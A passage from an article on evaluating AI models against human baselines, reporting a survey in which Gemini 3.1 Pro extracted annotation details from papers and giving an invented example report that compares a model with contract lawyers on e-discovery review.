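Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022. Studies that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than studies that created datasets. When details are missing, readers can't tell whether a low human score reflects a difficult task or poor preparation, although the annotators may have been trained. Reporting rates across the field may be even lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mentioned annotation in their titles or abstracts.

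In the survey, Kunilovskaya and colleagues also compared a model with people, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details from the papers. The model matched an adjudicated answer key 79.9 percent of the time, while people matched one another 79.2 percent of the time. Those figures use different reference standards, and the model matched individual people's labels from before adjudication only 74.8 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was still slightly higher for the model (0.602) than between people (0.585), so the model's performance was similar to theirs but not clearly better.

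### An example report

The report below completes the invented test of 20,000 documents. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a model can replace contract lawyers in the first reading of the remaining 380,000 e-mails in a price-fixing investigation |
| Claim set in advance | The model's recall is no more than 5 points below the lawyers'. If this holds, test whether it is higher |
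| Human baseline | The current workflow, in which one of 12 contract lawyers reads each document |
| Working conditions | Two to nine years' experience, four hours' training, usual pay, 500 hours of reading in total |
| Model | Model M, version of November 2, 2026, with the same instructions and attachments as the lawyers |
| Documents | A random 20,000 from the full collection of 400,000, with no search terms applied |
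| Operating point | Set on 3,000 separate pilot documents to match the lawyers' precision, then left unchanged |
| Answer key | Two senior lawyers with no other role in the test each labelled 2,730 documents from all four cells without seeing earlier decisions. A third settled their disagreements |
| Agreement on the key | Same label on 96% of the sample, F1 of 87% for relevant documents |
| Precision | Model 52.6%, lawyers 53.0% |
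| Recall | Model 84.0% (79 to 89), lawyers 72.6% (68 to 77) |
| Difference in recall | 11.4 points in the model's favour (7.5 to 15.4) |
| Found by one side only | An estimated 240 relevant documents by the model and 90 by the lawyers |
| Critical documents | Defined in advance as evidence of contact with a competitor about prices. In the sample, both sides found 20, the model alone found 4, the lawyers alone found 3, and none turned up among the documents that neither flagged |
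| Recall on critical documents | Model 92%, lawyers 85%, after weighting. Up to about 30 more could remain in the cell that neither side flagged, which would lower these figures to 67% and 61% |
| Limits | One collection and one team of lawyers. The answer key may share errors with either side |
| Conclusion | The model finds more relevant documents than the current workflow at about the same precision. The test can't show which side is better on critical documents. All three that only the lawyers found were short messages to competitors, so lawyers will continue to read every message sent to a competitor |
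| When to repeat the test | If the prompt, the model or the source of the documents changes |
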